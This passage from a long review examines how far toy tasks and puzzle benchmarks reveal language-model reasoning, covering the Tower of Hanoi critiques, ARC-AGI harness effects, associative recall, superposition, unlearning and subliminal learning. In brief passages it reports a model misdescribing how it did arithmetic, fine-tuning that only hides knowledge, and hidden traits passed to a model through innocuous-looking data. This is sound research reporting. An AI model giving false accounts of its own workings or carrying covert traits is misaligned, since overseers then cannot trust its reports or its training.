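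Lawsen also objected that long answers might not fit. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens and the solution for 13 takes 82,000, so a limit of 64,000 would make 13 disks impossible. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models choose to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can't explain most of the failures either, because it would leave a correct but unfinished list, and with eight disks models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255.

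Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. The result shows that a model can produce a correct general method even when it can't list every step. It is weaker evidence that the model worked out the method itself, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and its solution is probably in the training data. A better test would add an unfamiliar rule that makes the standard program wrong.

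In Blocks World, the prompt asked for the fewest possible moves, but the checking program accepted any valid solution. No known method quickly finds the shortest solution to every puzzle, though a nearly shortest one is easy to find. A model that followed its instructions may therefore have been attempting a much harder task than the one the researchers graded.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To shorten each answer, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together struggled from four disks onwards, often moving back and forth without making progress.

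On River Crossing, they used only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger boat makes the puzzle easier because two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and the group can repeat this until everyone is across. Each actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the group can't break the rule that makes the puzzle difficult. The solution for 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, but it only repeats this short routine. Solving it is therefore weak evidence that a model can plan under constraints, just as solving 99 × 99 mazes was weak evidence that the maze networks could handle a loop.

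### Why a sudden collapse may not mean a failure of reasoning

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the Apple design to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They proposed that as a puzzle grows, a model that follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should collapse suddenly. They found sudden collapses and concluded that the models use brittle heuristics.

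But a formula in the same paper undermines this test. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, it gets all *L* moves right with probability *p<sup>L</sup>*. Every extra disk roughly doubles *L*, so even a model that follows the right algorithm with a small, constant risk of error on each move will seem to fail abruptly as disks are added.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different account of the slips. They suggest that a model's attention is slightly wrong at every token, that these errors add up, and that the model gives a wrong output once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task *c*, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which errors can push the answer. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

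accuracy = 1 − *e*<sup>−1/(*rc*<sup>2</sup>)</sup>.

The following table compares the two accounts for a hypothetical model that solves the seven-disk puzzle half the time.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy with a constant risk per move | Accuracy when errors add up (*q* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 | 63 | 71% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 255 | 25% | 16% |
| 9 | 511 | 6% | 4% |
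| 10 | 1,023 | 0.4% | 1% |

In the third column, the model makes a mistake only about once in 184 moves. Both columns fall steeply, even though both models use the right method throughout. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't show whether a model reasons.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. (Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.) In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled ten disks in a random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the model a rule for finding which disk to move. To find the disk for move 12, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The last 1 is third from the right, so it moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves increased, and the decline matched the formula.

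A good fit is only modest evidence for the explanation, since a curve with two adjustable parameters can match many kinds of decline. A version of the formula that treats errors as independent fitted about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, though it worked once the prompt forced the model to use a particular method.

An experiment on multiplication provides better evidence because it changes the supposed cause. If models lose track of which digits to attend to, labelling each digit with its place should help. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that 47 becomes 4*x* + 7. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than before, and more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

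The Apple researchers could reply that a system that can't follow a given procedure for 255 steps has an important limitation, whatever the cause. That conclusion still holds for the models they tested. But their results don't show that the models lacked the right method, because models that knew the method and made occasional mistakes would produce much the same results.

A better design would record what kind of mistake a model makes. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and asks for both the next move and the resulting position. A wrong move means the model chose badly, while a right move with a wrong position means it lost track of the puzzle. In one condition, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so earlier text can't distract it.

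Newer models can solve larger puzzles before their performance collapses, but the collapse has not clearly gone away. Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview and still reported steep falls in scores on large puzzles. Their checking program for Checker Jumping wrongly let a checker jump over another of its own colour, but that mistake could only have raised the models' scores. In *BeyondBench* (2025), GPT-5 scored about 72% on the hardest group of tasks, while most models with public weights could handle three to five disks and failed completely at six or more. Companies have since released stronger models, so these figures don't give the current limit.

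### Chain-of-thought reasoning on unfamiliar combinations

The Apple researchers could only guess which puzzles their models had been trained on. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by training small transformers from scratch. It tests whether *chain of thought*, writing out intermediate steps, still works on problems unlike those they were trained on.

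The models transform short strings of letters. One transformation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves every letter one place to the right and brings the last letter to the front, so ABCD becomes DABC. Each problem requires two transformations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

The models were essentially perfect on new strings when they had seen the combination of transformations in training. When the researchers trained them on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, the models got almost no complete solutions right. Accuracy also fell when the strings were longer or shorter than in training or the prompt was worded differently. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that disappears outside the training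 distribution.

Some models gave the right answer with the wrong steps. This can happen because the order of the two different transformations doesn't affect the result:

| Order | Start | Intermediate string | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the letters, then move them | ABCD | NOPQ | QNOP |
| Move the letters, then replace them | ABCD | DABC | QNOP |

A model that had learned only the first order could answer every question about the second correctly. The two orders produce different intermediate strings, so here the written steps, unlike the answers, can show whether the model has learned the second order.

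The experiment shows convincingly that a model can write fluent steps without having learned a general method, but it is much weaker evidence about large models. Training on three combinations provides little signal that any two transformations can combine, whereas a large language model is trained on an enormous variety of procedures. Such variety can matter a great deal. Lake and Baroni's transformer learned to combine "jump" with other words only after training on many versions of SCAN. To support a conclusion about large models, Zhao and colleagues would need to show that the failure remains as the number of transformations in training grows.

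### Artificial word problems

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) reached much more optimistic conclusions after training a model from scratch on iGSM, a set of computer-generated school mathematics word problems introduced in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*. *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (Davis, 2024) reproduces an "easy" iGSM problem about schools, their studios and the bags in each studio. The task is to find how many backpacks Central High has.

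All the arithmetic is modulo 23. The solution takes six steps:

1. A dance studio has 17 school daypacks.
2. A film studio has 13 messenger backpacks.
3. Central High's number of film studios is the sum of these, 17 + 13 = 30, which becomes 7.
4. A film studio's number of school daypacks is 12 more than the sum of the last two results, 12 + 13 + 7 = 32, which becomes 9.
5. A film studio's number of backpacks is 9 + 13 = 22.
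6. Central High therefore has 7 × 22 = 154 backpacks, which becomes 16.

The problem contains no instruction to multiply in the last step, so the model has to infer that step from the fact that the studios belong to the school and the backpacks to the studios. The problem also includes two facts about Riverview High that the solution doesn't need.

Ye and colleagues trained a modified version of GPT-2, an early language model, on problems of this kind. It solved 99% of new problems similar to those in training, and also did well on problems with 21 operations, though it had trained on problems with at most 15. Its solutions almost always left out unnecessary calculations. The researchers examined its internal activity and concluded that it had computed which quantities were needed before it wrote the first step.

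Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that these results reveal almost nothing about how large language models solve ordinary word problems. The puzzles' sentences are repetitive and often meaningless, and their arithmetic, which is modulo 23, has no connection to real quantities. For example, seven children with 20 cookies each would have two cookies in total. Ordinary word problems also require common sense, such as knowing that a farmer who sells milk has less milk afterwards.

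Ye and colleagues called their dataset highly diverse because the longer problems have at least 90 trillion solution templates, but reaching that number takes only four or five choices for each of the 21 operations. Davis counts just 1,587 basic sums, differences and products modulo 23, and considers 99% accuracy unsurprising.

He is right that success on iGSM does not show that a model can understand a story about milk. Ye and colleagues deliberately left out common sense so that they could study the arithmetic by itself. This is a good reason to use artificial problems, but it means that the results apply only to the arithmetic.

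Davis is less convincing when he dismisses the longer problems. He compares the test to training a classifier on cats and toasters, then finding that it can also tell dogs from blenders. But many networks have failed on longer examples of tasks with equally simple rules, such as SCAN, so going from 15 operations to 21 is a real but modest achievement.

He also argues that the finding about planning adds nothing, because a model couldn't reliably write the shortest solution without first working out the whole solution. That seems too strong, because although the model has to determine that the next quantity is needed before it writes each step, it could in principle do this one step at a time. Examining its activity could therefore reveal something that its answers don't.

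Davis has a better objection to another of the paper's claims. The model seemed to work out how quantities depend on one another even when the question didn't require it, and Ye and colleagues called this a skill beyond what was needed to fit the training data. Davis points out that the model was trained to predict the next token, not just to solve the problem. Knowing these dependencies probably helps with that prediction, so the skill may have been useful for fitting the training data.

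### Small models that refine their answers

If language models struggle with long puzzles, a much smaller network designed for puzzles might do better. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a network with 27 million parameters that trains on about 1,000 examples of a task, without earlier training on language. It has a slow-updating module and a fast-updating one. An outer loop repeatedly feeds the network's result back in so it can improve its answer.

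The network did well on difficult Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but its results on ARC-AGI attracted the most attention. François Chollet introduced this collection of puzzles in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs it. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported a score of about 40%, remarkable for such a small network.

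HRM scored 32% on ARC Prize's own hidden puzzles. ARC Prize then changed or removed parts of the system to find out why it worked, and published the results as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025).

| What ARC Prize changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size | The score stayed within a few percentage points |
| Allowed one round of refinement instead of none | The score rose by about 13 points |
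| Trained only on the example pairs from the puzzles used for evaluation | The score was about 31%, compared with 41% with all the training data |
| Used fewer altered copies of each puzzle | About 300 copies worked nearly as well as 1,000 |

The first two rows show that most of the gain came from repeated refinement and little from the hierarchy in the model's name. The full system contained both, so a high score alone could not have shown this.

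The other rows qualify the figure of "about 1,000 examples". The researchers rotated, reflected and recoloured the puzzles to make many more, and the network could learn from these copies that such changes don't affect the underlying rule. The network also trained on the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, which is allowed because only the final answers are hidden from solvers. But it identified each puzzle by a code it had learned in training, so it couldn't attempt a new puzzle without more training. Its score is therefore better evidence that it can learn particular rules from a few examples than that it has a general ability to reason about new ones.

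*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design further. Its Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters and uses a single two-layer network to update both its working notes and its current answer. The paper reports scores of 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 87% on the difficult Sudoku puzzles, where the larger model had scored 55%. These results fit ARC Prize's finding that the hierarchy wasn't essential. They also show that a small network can perform well when its design suits the task, although a network trained on Sudoku can't use what it has learned to solve a maze.

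### Finding a rule and applying it

To solve a puzzle from examples, a system has to find the rule and then apply it correctly. A single score for the final answer can't show which step failed.

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) separated proposing a rule from applying it. GPT-4 proposed a rule, and a conventional program applied it to the examples. If the rule failed on some of them, GPT-4 received the mistakes and proposed another. For instance, if the list 2, 5, 9 gives 2 and the list 1, 4, 6 gives 1, the rule could be "take the first number" or "take the smallest". For the list 8, 3, 5, the first rule gives 8 and the second gives 3, so the right answer would let the model correct a wrong guess.

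One of the tasks Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 was the small language that Lake, Linzen and Baroni had taught to people with 14 examples. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 61.7% of the new instructions right, but there was no version of the language for which it got every instruction right. When it wrote rules for a program to apply, with up to three rounds of correction, it got 98.2% of instructions right and was perfect on 95% of the versions. GPT-4 could therefore find good rules, but when it was asked to apply them itself, the share of perfect results fell from over 80% to almost zero.

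Mancoridis and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025. Models that could define a concept often failed to use it. A model could have memorised the definition of a haiku, but in the 2023 experiment it had to work out the rules of an invented language from the examples, so memorisation cannot explain the gap there. However, GPT-4 is now very old, and models make small mistakes on long, exact procedures such as applying a grammar with nested rules.

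A more recent paper, *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026), found the opposite pattern in models that can process images. A model sees one picture that shows an unfamiliar concept and a few that don't, then has to decide whether the concept appears in a new picture. The title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and can't tell whether it means the rabbit, part of the rabbit or something else.

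The artificial pictures show animals with a shape, a texture and a pattern, and one of these attributes defines the concept. Suppose the positive example is a cat-shaped, woolly, striped animal and a negative example is a dog-shaped, woolly, striped one. The two differ only in shape, so a model with the information that a single attribute defines the concept can infer that this attribute is the cat shape.

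Without that knowledge, the examples don't determine the answer. Three attributes can form seven concepts, counting combinations, and the negative example rules out only "woolly", "striped" and "woolly and striped". Four concepts remain, including "cat-shaped" and "cat-shaped and woolly". The first includes a smooth cat and the second doesn't, so a model that says a smooth cat doesn't fit has made no logical mistake.

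Each score below is the average of the accuracy on pictures that show the concept and the accuracy on pictures that don't, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Told only which examples are positive and negative | Also told that one shape, texture or pattern defines the concept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 71.4% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74.8% | 90.4% |

Ogata and colleagues attribute the difference to models' difficulty in working out which kinds of concept to consider. That probably explains part of the difference, but some answers marked wrong in the first column may come from reasonable concepts that the examples hadn't ruled out.

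The researchers tested 16 models with public weights under easier conditions to separate perception from reasoning. When they told the models the rule, 13 of the 16 scored 100%. When the models instead got a correct description of every picture's attributes and had to find the rule, most did much worse. For example, Qwen3-VL 32B fell to 77.7% and Gemma 4 31B to 84.9%. InternVL3.5 38B still scored 95.9%, and its main problem was recognising the attributes in the pictures.

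These models could apply a rule they were given but often couldn't find it, while GPT-4 could find rules but not apply them. Both results can hold because the rules differ so much in difficulty. Checking whether an animal is striped takes one step, whereas translating an instruction in the invented language can take many. The gap between knowing a rule and using it therefore varies from task to task.

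The researchers also used photographs of 297 recently described species, almost all of them animals. The model saw one photograph of the new species and three of other species. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 97.5% when the other species shared only a phylum with the new one, and 75.7% when they belonged to the same genus.

Some models that had done badly on the artificial pictures did well on the photographs. Gemma 4 12B scored 61.0% on the artificial set, even when told what kind of rule to look for, but averaged 86.1% on the photographs, almost the same as GPT-6.1 Terra's 86.2%. One reason may be that overall resemblance is a much better clue in the photographs. BioCLIP 2, which the researchers used only to measure how similar two pictures are, averaged 78.4% on the photographs, while similar methods scored only about 61% on the artificial pictures. Because the photographs are more realistic, they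 are a worse test of whether a model has ruled out the wrong concepts.

### What a score on ARC-AGI measures

The first version of ARC-AGI gives the solver all the examples at once. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to explore small games without instructions, find out what its actions do and work out the goal. It therefore has to remember what it has tried, so the result depends more on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

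*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats models from different companies alike. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text available to a model as it works.

The model was the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference must come mainly from the harness. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model couldn't work out the rules of more than a third of the material, but the second score shows that it could with better support. This is the same mistake as inferring that a model doesn't know the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi because it failed to list the moves correctly.

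The lower score is still valid for comparing models. ARC Prize uses the standard harness for this because it would be unfair to compare one company's model with special support to another's without it. The higher score is more useful for judging what a complete system can do. Neither score measures reasoning alone, and ARC Prize did not claim that the result made Astra a general intelligence.

The two scores also don't show why the second harness helped. It may have kept useful observations that the standard one lost, or organised them in a way that partly worked out the rule for the model. To find out, researchers could switch off its features one at a time, as ARC Prize did with the parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. They could also give the same features to a weaker model. If the weaker model improved just as much, the standard harness had probably limited both models. If it hardly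 improved, the features would seem to help only a model that can already make good use of what it remembers.

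## What has carried over from toy tasks to realistic models

Few researchers care about XOR, SCAN or the second-largest of ten numbers for their own sake. They study such tasks in the hope of *transfer*, which means that a toy-task result also holds, for the same reason, in a realistic model or dataset. The evidence for transfer comes in three strengths:

| What researchers find | What it leaves open |
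|---|---|
| The same behaviour appears in a realistic model | Whether it has the same cause |
| The same mechanism appears | Whether they noticed the similarities and passed over the differences |
| The toy result predicts a measurement that someone makes afterwards | Whether the prediction came true for the expected reason |

A successful prediction is the hardest of these to get by luck or selective reporting, but it can still mislead. *Pre-pretraining* means training a language model on artificial data before it sees ordinary text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 52.7% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 48.7% for a model that wasn't. The pre-pretrained model did worse on some other tests. The paper concludes that the benefit survives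 in larger models, but not because the artificial data taught them something like grammar. The most convincing cases therefore combine a successful prediction with evidence about the mechanism.

### Associative recall

Associative recall is the ability to complete a pattern from earlier in the same text. In the simplest toy version, a network receives pairs such as A 4 B 3 C 6, then B, and must output 3. The pairs change every time, so memorising them does not help.

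Attention handles this well because it compares each token with every earlier one, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Researchers therefore designed layers called gated convolutions, which need less computation and combine earlier tokens using weights that depend on how far back each token is. These layers solved the toy task perfectly, which suggested that they could replace attention in language models.

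In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and found that the toy task's suggestion was wrong about the ability the task was supposed to test. The gated convolutions were worse than attention models by up to 2.1 points of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that completed a rare pair seen earlier in the text, although these were only 6.4% of all tokens. On such tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated convolution with 1.4 billion.

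The earlier associative recall task had only one query per sequence, always in the same place, and a very small vocabulary. Arora and colleagues replaced it with *multi-query associative recall*, which has 8,192 symbols and many queries per sequence. After A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, for example, the queries A, C, F, E and B should produce 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The match for A is 10 places back, the one for C is 7 back and the one for B is 12 back. Fixed weights for each distance work poorly when the distances vary like this. Attention with a width of 64 solved the task at every sequence length tested, but gated convolutions needed a width at least as large as the sequence length.

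This explanation implies that a language model needs attention mainly at tokens that have occurred before. The researchers tested this by adding three attention layers to a gated-convolution model and letting the layers act only on repeated tokens. As a control, they let the layers act on random tokens instead.

| Model (about 360 million parameters) | Perplexity on all tokens | Perplexity on tokens that need recall |
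|---|---|---|
| Attention throughout | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| Gated convolutions only | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| With attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 |
| With attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 |

The prediction came true, and the control shows that the placement of attention mattered. But Arora and colleagues had located the problem in real text before they designed the new toy task, so the task helped explain the gap but wasn't how they found it.

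Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, tested whether they could use toy scores to identify good architectures before training them at full size. They used six tasks: three kinds of recall, copying selected tokens, compressing a sequence into one token, and memorising fixed facts. After testing 21 small designs, they trained more than 500 language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Among successive versions of one architecture, higher toy scores went with lower perplexity. Designs that alternated different kinds of layer did best on the toy tasks and also reduced perplexity by up to 20% for the same amount of computation.

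The relationship was noisier between different families of architecture. Scores on the memorisation task predicted nothing, perhaps because all the designs did about equally well on it. The ranking of the language models also changed considerably when they read text one byte at a time, so a single toy ranking can't match both orders.

Some of the differences on recall tasks came from tuning. In more than 3,000 training runs, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025, *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*) found that recurrent models succeeded only within a narrow range of learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), which earlier comparisons could easily have missed. With a finer search, the recurrent model Mamba solved sequences it had previously seemed unable to handle.

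The number of layers could change which architecture did better. Attention always solved the task with two layers but did no better than guessing with one, while a well-tuned Mamba needed only one. Attention needs two layers because its usual solution, the *induction head*, has two steps. The first layer records at each token which token came before it. The next layer finds an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

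### Having the capacity but not the skill

*MDN* (2026) still introduces multi-query recall as "highly predictive of language modeling performance". Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, show why that needs qualifying. They studied linear attention, which saves computation by storing everything it has read in a table of fixed size. In its simplest form, each pair of a key *k* and a value *v* adds *kv*<sup>T</sup> to the table, and a query *q* retrieves

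Σ(*q* · *k<sub>i</sub>*)*v<sub>i</sub>*.

If two keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), looking up the first returns *v*<sub>1</sub> + 0.6*v*<sub>2</sub>. Overlapping keys interfere, and the interference grows as the table fills.

In small experiments, the number of pairs a layer could recall was about its table size divided by 36, for a vocabulary close to that of a real language model. This rule predicted that one layer of the researchers' own language models, with a table some 30 times larger than any in the small experiments, could recall roughly 3,600 pairs. When they trained single layers of that size on 4,096 pairs, one kind recalled 3,442 and another 3,018, about 4% and 16% fewer than predicted. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines the corresponding relationship for Mamba.

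This was a real prediction, but the larger test was still a toy task. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained whole language models on ordinary web text, the ones with linear attention recalled poorly over long distances. On rare tokens that reappeared after the same preceding token at least 512 tokens later, their perplexity was about 1.7 to 2.3 times that of the models with ordinary attention.

Lack of memory is an unlikely explanation, since these models read only 4,096 tokens at a time and a single layer could learn to recall thousands of pairs. The researchers suspected that ordinary text gives too little practice, because only 1.7% of its tokens required this kind of recall. For the last fifth of training, they repeated some sentences within the text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from a longer context. The models then matched a normally trained attention model at long-distance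 recall, but the change made them slightly worse at general language modelling.

The toy task therefore revealed a real weakness, but the most obvious explanation for that weakness, the limited size of the table, didn't carry over to realistic models. This doesn't overturn Arora and colleagues' explanation for gated convolutions, which are a different design.

The gap between attention and linear models was larger when the test more closely resembled the toy task. In one experiment, the researchers changed the answers in documents and checked whether models gave the new ones. With ordinary questions, the attention model did so 16.4% of the time and the best linear model 14.4%. When the prompt repeated the four words just before the answer, the figures were 73.8% and 60.3%. A toy query is also an exact copy of its key, so it tests something that ordinary questions may hardly measure.

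### Predictions tested on larger models

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, Allen-Zhu (2025) considers associative recall too shallow a task for comparing architectures, because even very small networks can solve it. The paper replaces it with five harder tasks. In one, a model reads a shuffled list of links such as A→C, C→F and F→B, and must say what comes three steps after A without writing down the intermediate steps. The others test how well a model can follow many dependencies at once, store facts, do mental arithmetic and learn nested grammatical structures.

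In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, these tasks showed a large benefit from *Canon layers*, which let each token draw directly on its neighbours. If *h<sub>t</sub>* is the network's activity at token *t*, a Canon layer changes it to

*h<sub>t</sub>* + *w*<sub>0</sub>*h<sub>t</sub>* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>*t*−2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*h*<sub>*t*−3</sub>,

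where the *w*s are learned weights. At a scale that universities can afford, 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, most differences between carefully tuned architectures disappeared into the noise. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, therefore trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Each of the largest runs cost about $100,000.

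| Result on the toy tasks | Result in the larger models |
|---|---|
| Canon layers help transformers | The worst run with them beat the best run without them in all four settings, on an average of 13 benchmarks |
| With Canon layers, a simple form of linear attention rivals more elaborate designs | It matched one and outperformed the other at every size |
| Transformers can reason through more steps than linear models | Unclear, because no model reliably beat guessing on a two-step question |

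The two-step question gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those others was born. Guessing among the three years is right a third of the time. The largest transformers were right about 50% of the time, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text surrounded the facts.

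The first row of the table is among the clearest successful predictions from toy tasks. Allen-Zhu published the result for small transformers in May 2025 and released the larger transformers that July. The order is less clear for the second row, because a later version of the first paper added one of the elaborate designs.

Allen-Zhu even suggests that toy tasks may be a better guide than realistic training for comparing architectures. The complaint about noisy benchmarks is fair, but the suggestion is risky as a general rule. Nothing can count against a toy result if it is treated as confirmed when large models show the same difference, and as an early sign of a difference that will appear later when they show none.

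### Arithmetic in language models

Small networks trained on modular addition learn an algorithm that arranges numbers in circles, which suggested looking for the same arrangement in language models. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a similar one in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). In three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, they could approximate the internal representation of a number by a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 and 46 share a position because they have the same last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add by rotating these helices, much as the small networks do.

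*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a less tidy mechanism, which it calls a "bag of heuristics". Many of the neurons that mattered for arithmetic responded to one simple pattern each, such as an answer within a certain range or a number with a certain remainder, and made matching answers more likely. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the answer ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

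These accounts are more compatible than they sound. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 follows a pattern that repeats every 10 numbers, so one researcher might describe it as a heuristic and another as part of a wave. The use of repeating patterns to narrow down the answer has carried over, but it is less certain that the whole algorithm has.

Language models learn from numbers written in base 10, which probably explains why their circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The toy task deliberately removed base 10 notation by representing numbers as arbitrary symbols.

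### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied how a network could store more features than it has dimensions. It trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. When features were often active, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, the networks kept more of them by representing them with overlapping directions, which the paper calls *superposition*.

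One arrangement places five features in two dimensions, like the corners of a pentagon. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the readings for the five features in order are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative values with zero leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, each has a reading of only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.62. The same steps would then leave only feature 2, even though it is inactive. Superposition therefore works only if such combinations are rare.

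"Toy Models of Superposition" suggested that single neurons in real networks respond to unrelated things because each one helps represent many overlapping features, and that a method that assumes few features are active at once could separate them. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2023 and 2024 with sparse autoencoders, extracting thousands and then millions of features from language models. Many of the features seemed to have clear meanings. Amplifying one for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude talk about the bridge constantly.

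Later results, including the tests by Korznikov and colleagues and by Mueller and colleagues, were much less encouraging. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler classifiers detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and it gave the autoencoders a lower priority.

Experiments with toy networks showed that superposition is possible and when it helps. But the experimenters built the data from a list of separate features, so the results could not show that a language model's activity is also made up of separate features.

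### Catastrophic overtraining

More training data normally makes a language model better. But stylised models suggested that training for longer could make a model worse after fine-tuning (a little further training for a particular purpose), according to ICML's *Beyond benchmarks*, the abstract of a talk on "spherical cows" in language-model research. The researchers tested this on OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens performed worse than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. They call this effect *catastrophic overtraining*.

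*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the difficulty arises because longer training makes the weights more sensitive to change. As a simplified illustration, suppose that changing a weight by δ raises the loss by ½*c*δ². If longer training increases *c* from 1 to 4, the same change raises the loss four times as much, which could outweigh what the model gained from the extra data.

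This case is valuable because few people would have thought to compare the two versions after fine-tuning without the results from the stylised models. The comparison shows that the effect can happen in a realistic model, but one pair of versions is too few to tell how common it is.

### MNIST in both directions

*Omniscaling to MNIST*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, proposes a test for new ideas: a method meant to work on powerful future systems should also work on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. One reason for using MNIST is speed, as the essay's code trains 256 small networks in 15 seconds.

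The essay describes a project on *unlearning*, which aims to remove some of a model's knowledge. The team suspected that fine-tuning only hides that knowledge. They fine-tuned a digit-recognising network until its outputs nearly matched those of a network that had never trained on the digits 2 to 9. When they then trained both networks on those digits, the fine-tuned one learned them much more easily, so it must have kept information about them that didn't show in its outputs.

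As a remedy, the team proposed distillation, in which a new network with random weights learns to copy the first one's outputs. Since the hidden knowledge doesn't show in the outputs, the new network shouldn't acquire it. Later experiments on language models gave essentially the same results, so in this case the toy result carried over to realistic models.

Subliminal learning was found in language models first and then reproduced in a toy task. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of GPT-4 came to prefer a particular animal after training on lists of ordinary-looking numbers written by another copy that favoured that animal. To test whether this was a quirk of language models, the researchers tried it on MNIST. They used images of random noise to train a "student" network to copy a few of a "teacher" network's outputs that had nothing to do with digits.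 The student still learned to recognise many digits, provided that it had started with the same weights as the teacher.

A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the student and teacher start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Any given output of the teacher then differs from the student's by about *g* · Δ, where *g* is the gradient of that output at the starting weights. Training the student to remove this difference changes its weights by a positive multiple of (*g* · Δ)*g*. The part of this change along Δ is proportional to (*g* · Δ)², which is never negative, so copying any output tends to move the student towards the teacher. The argument fails if the starting weights differ. The effect in language models also largely disappeared when student and teacher came from different base models, which is some evidence that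 the mechanism is the same.

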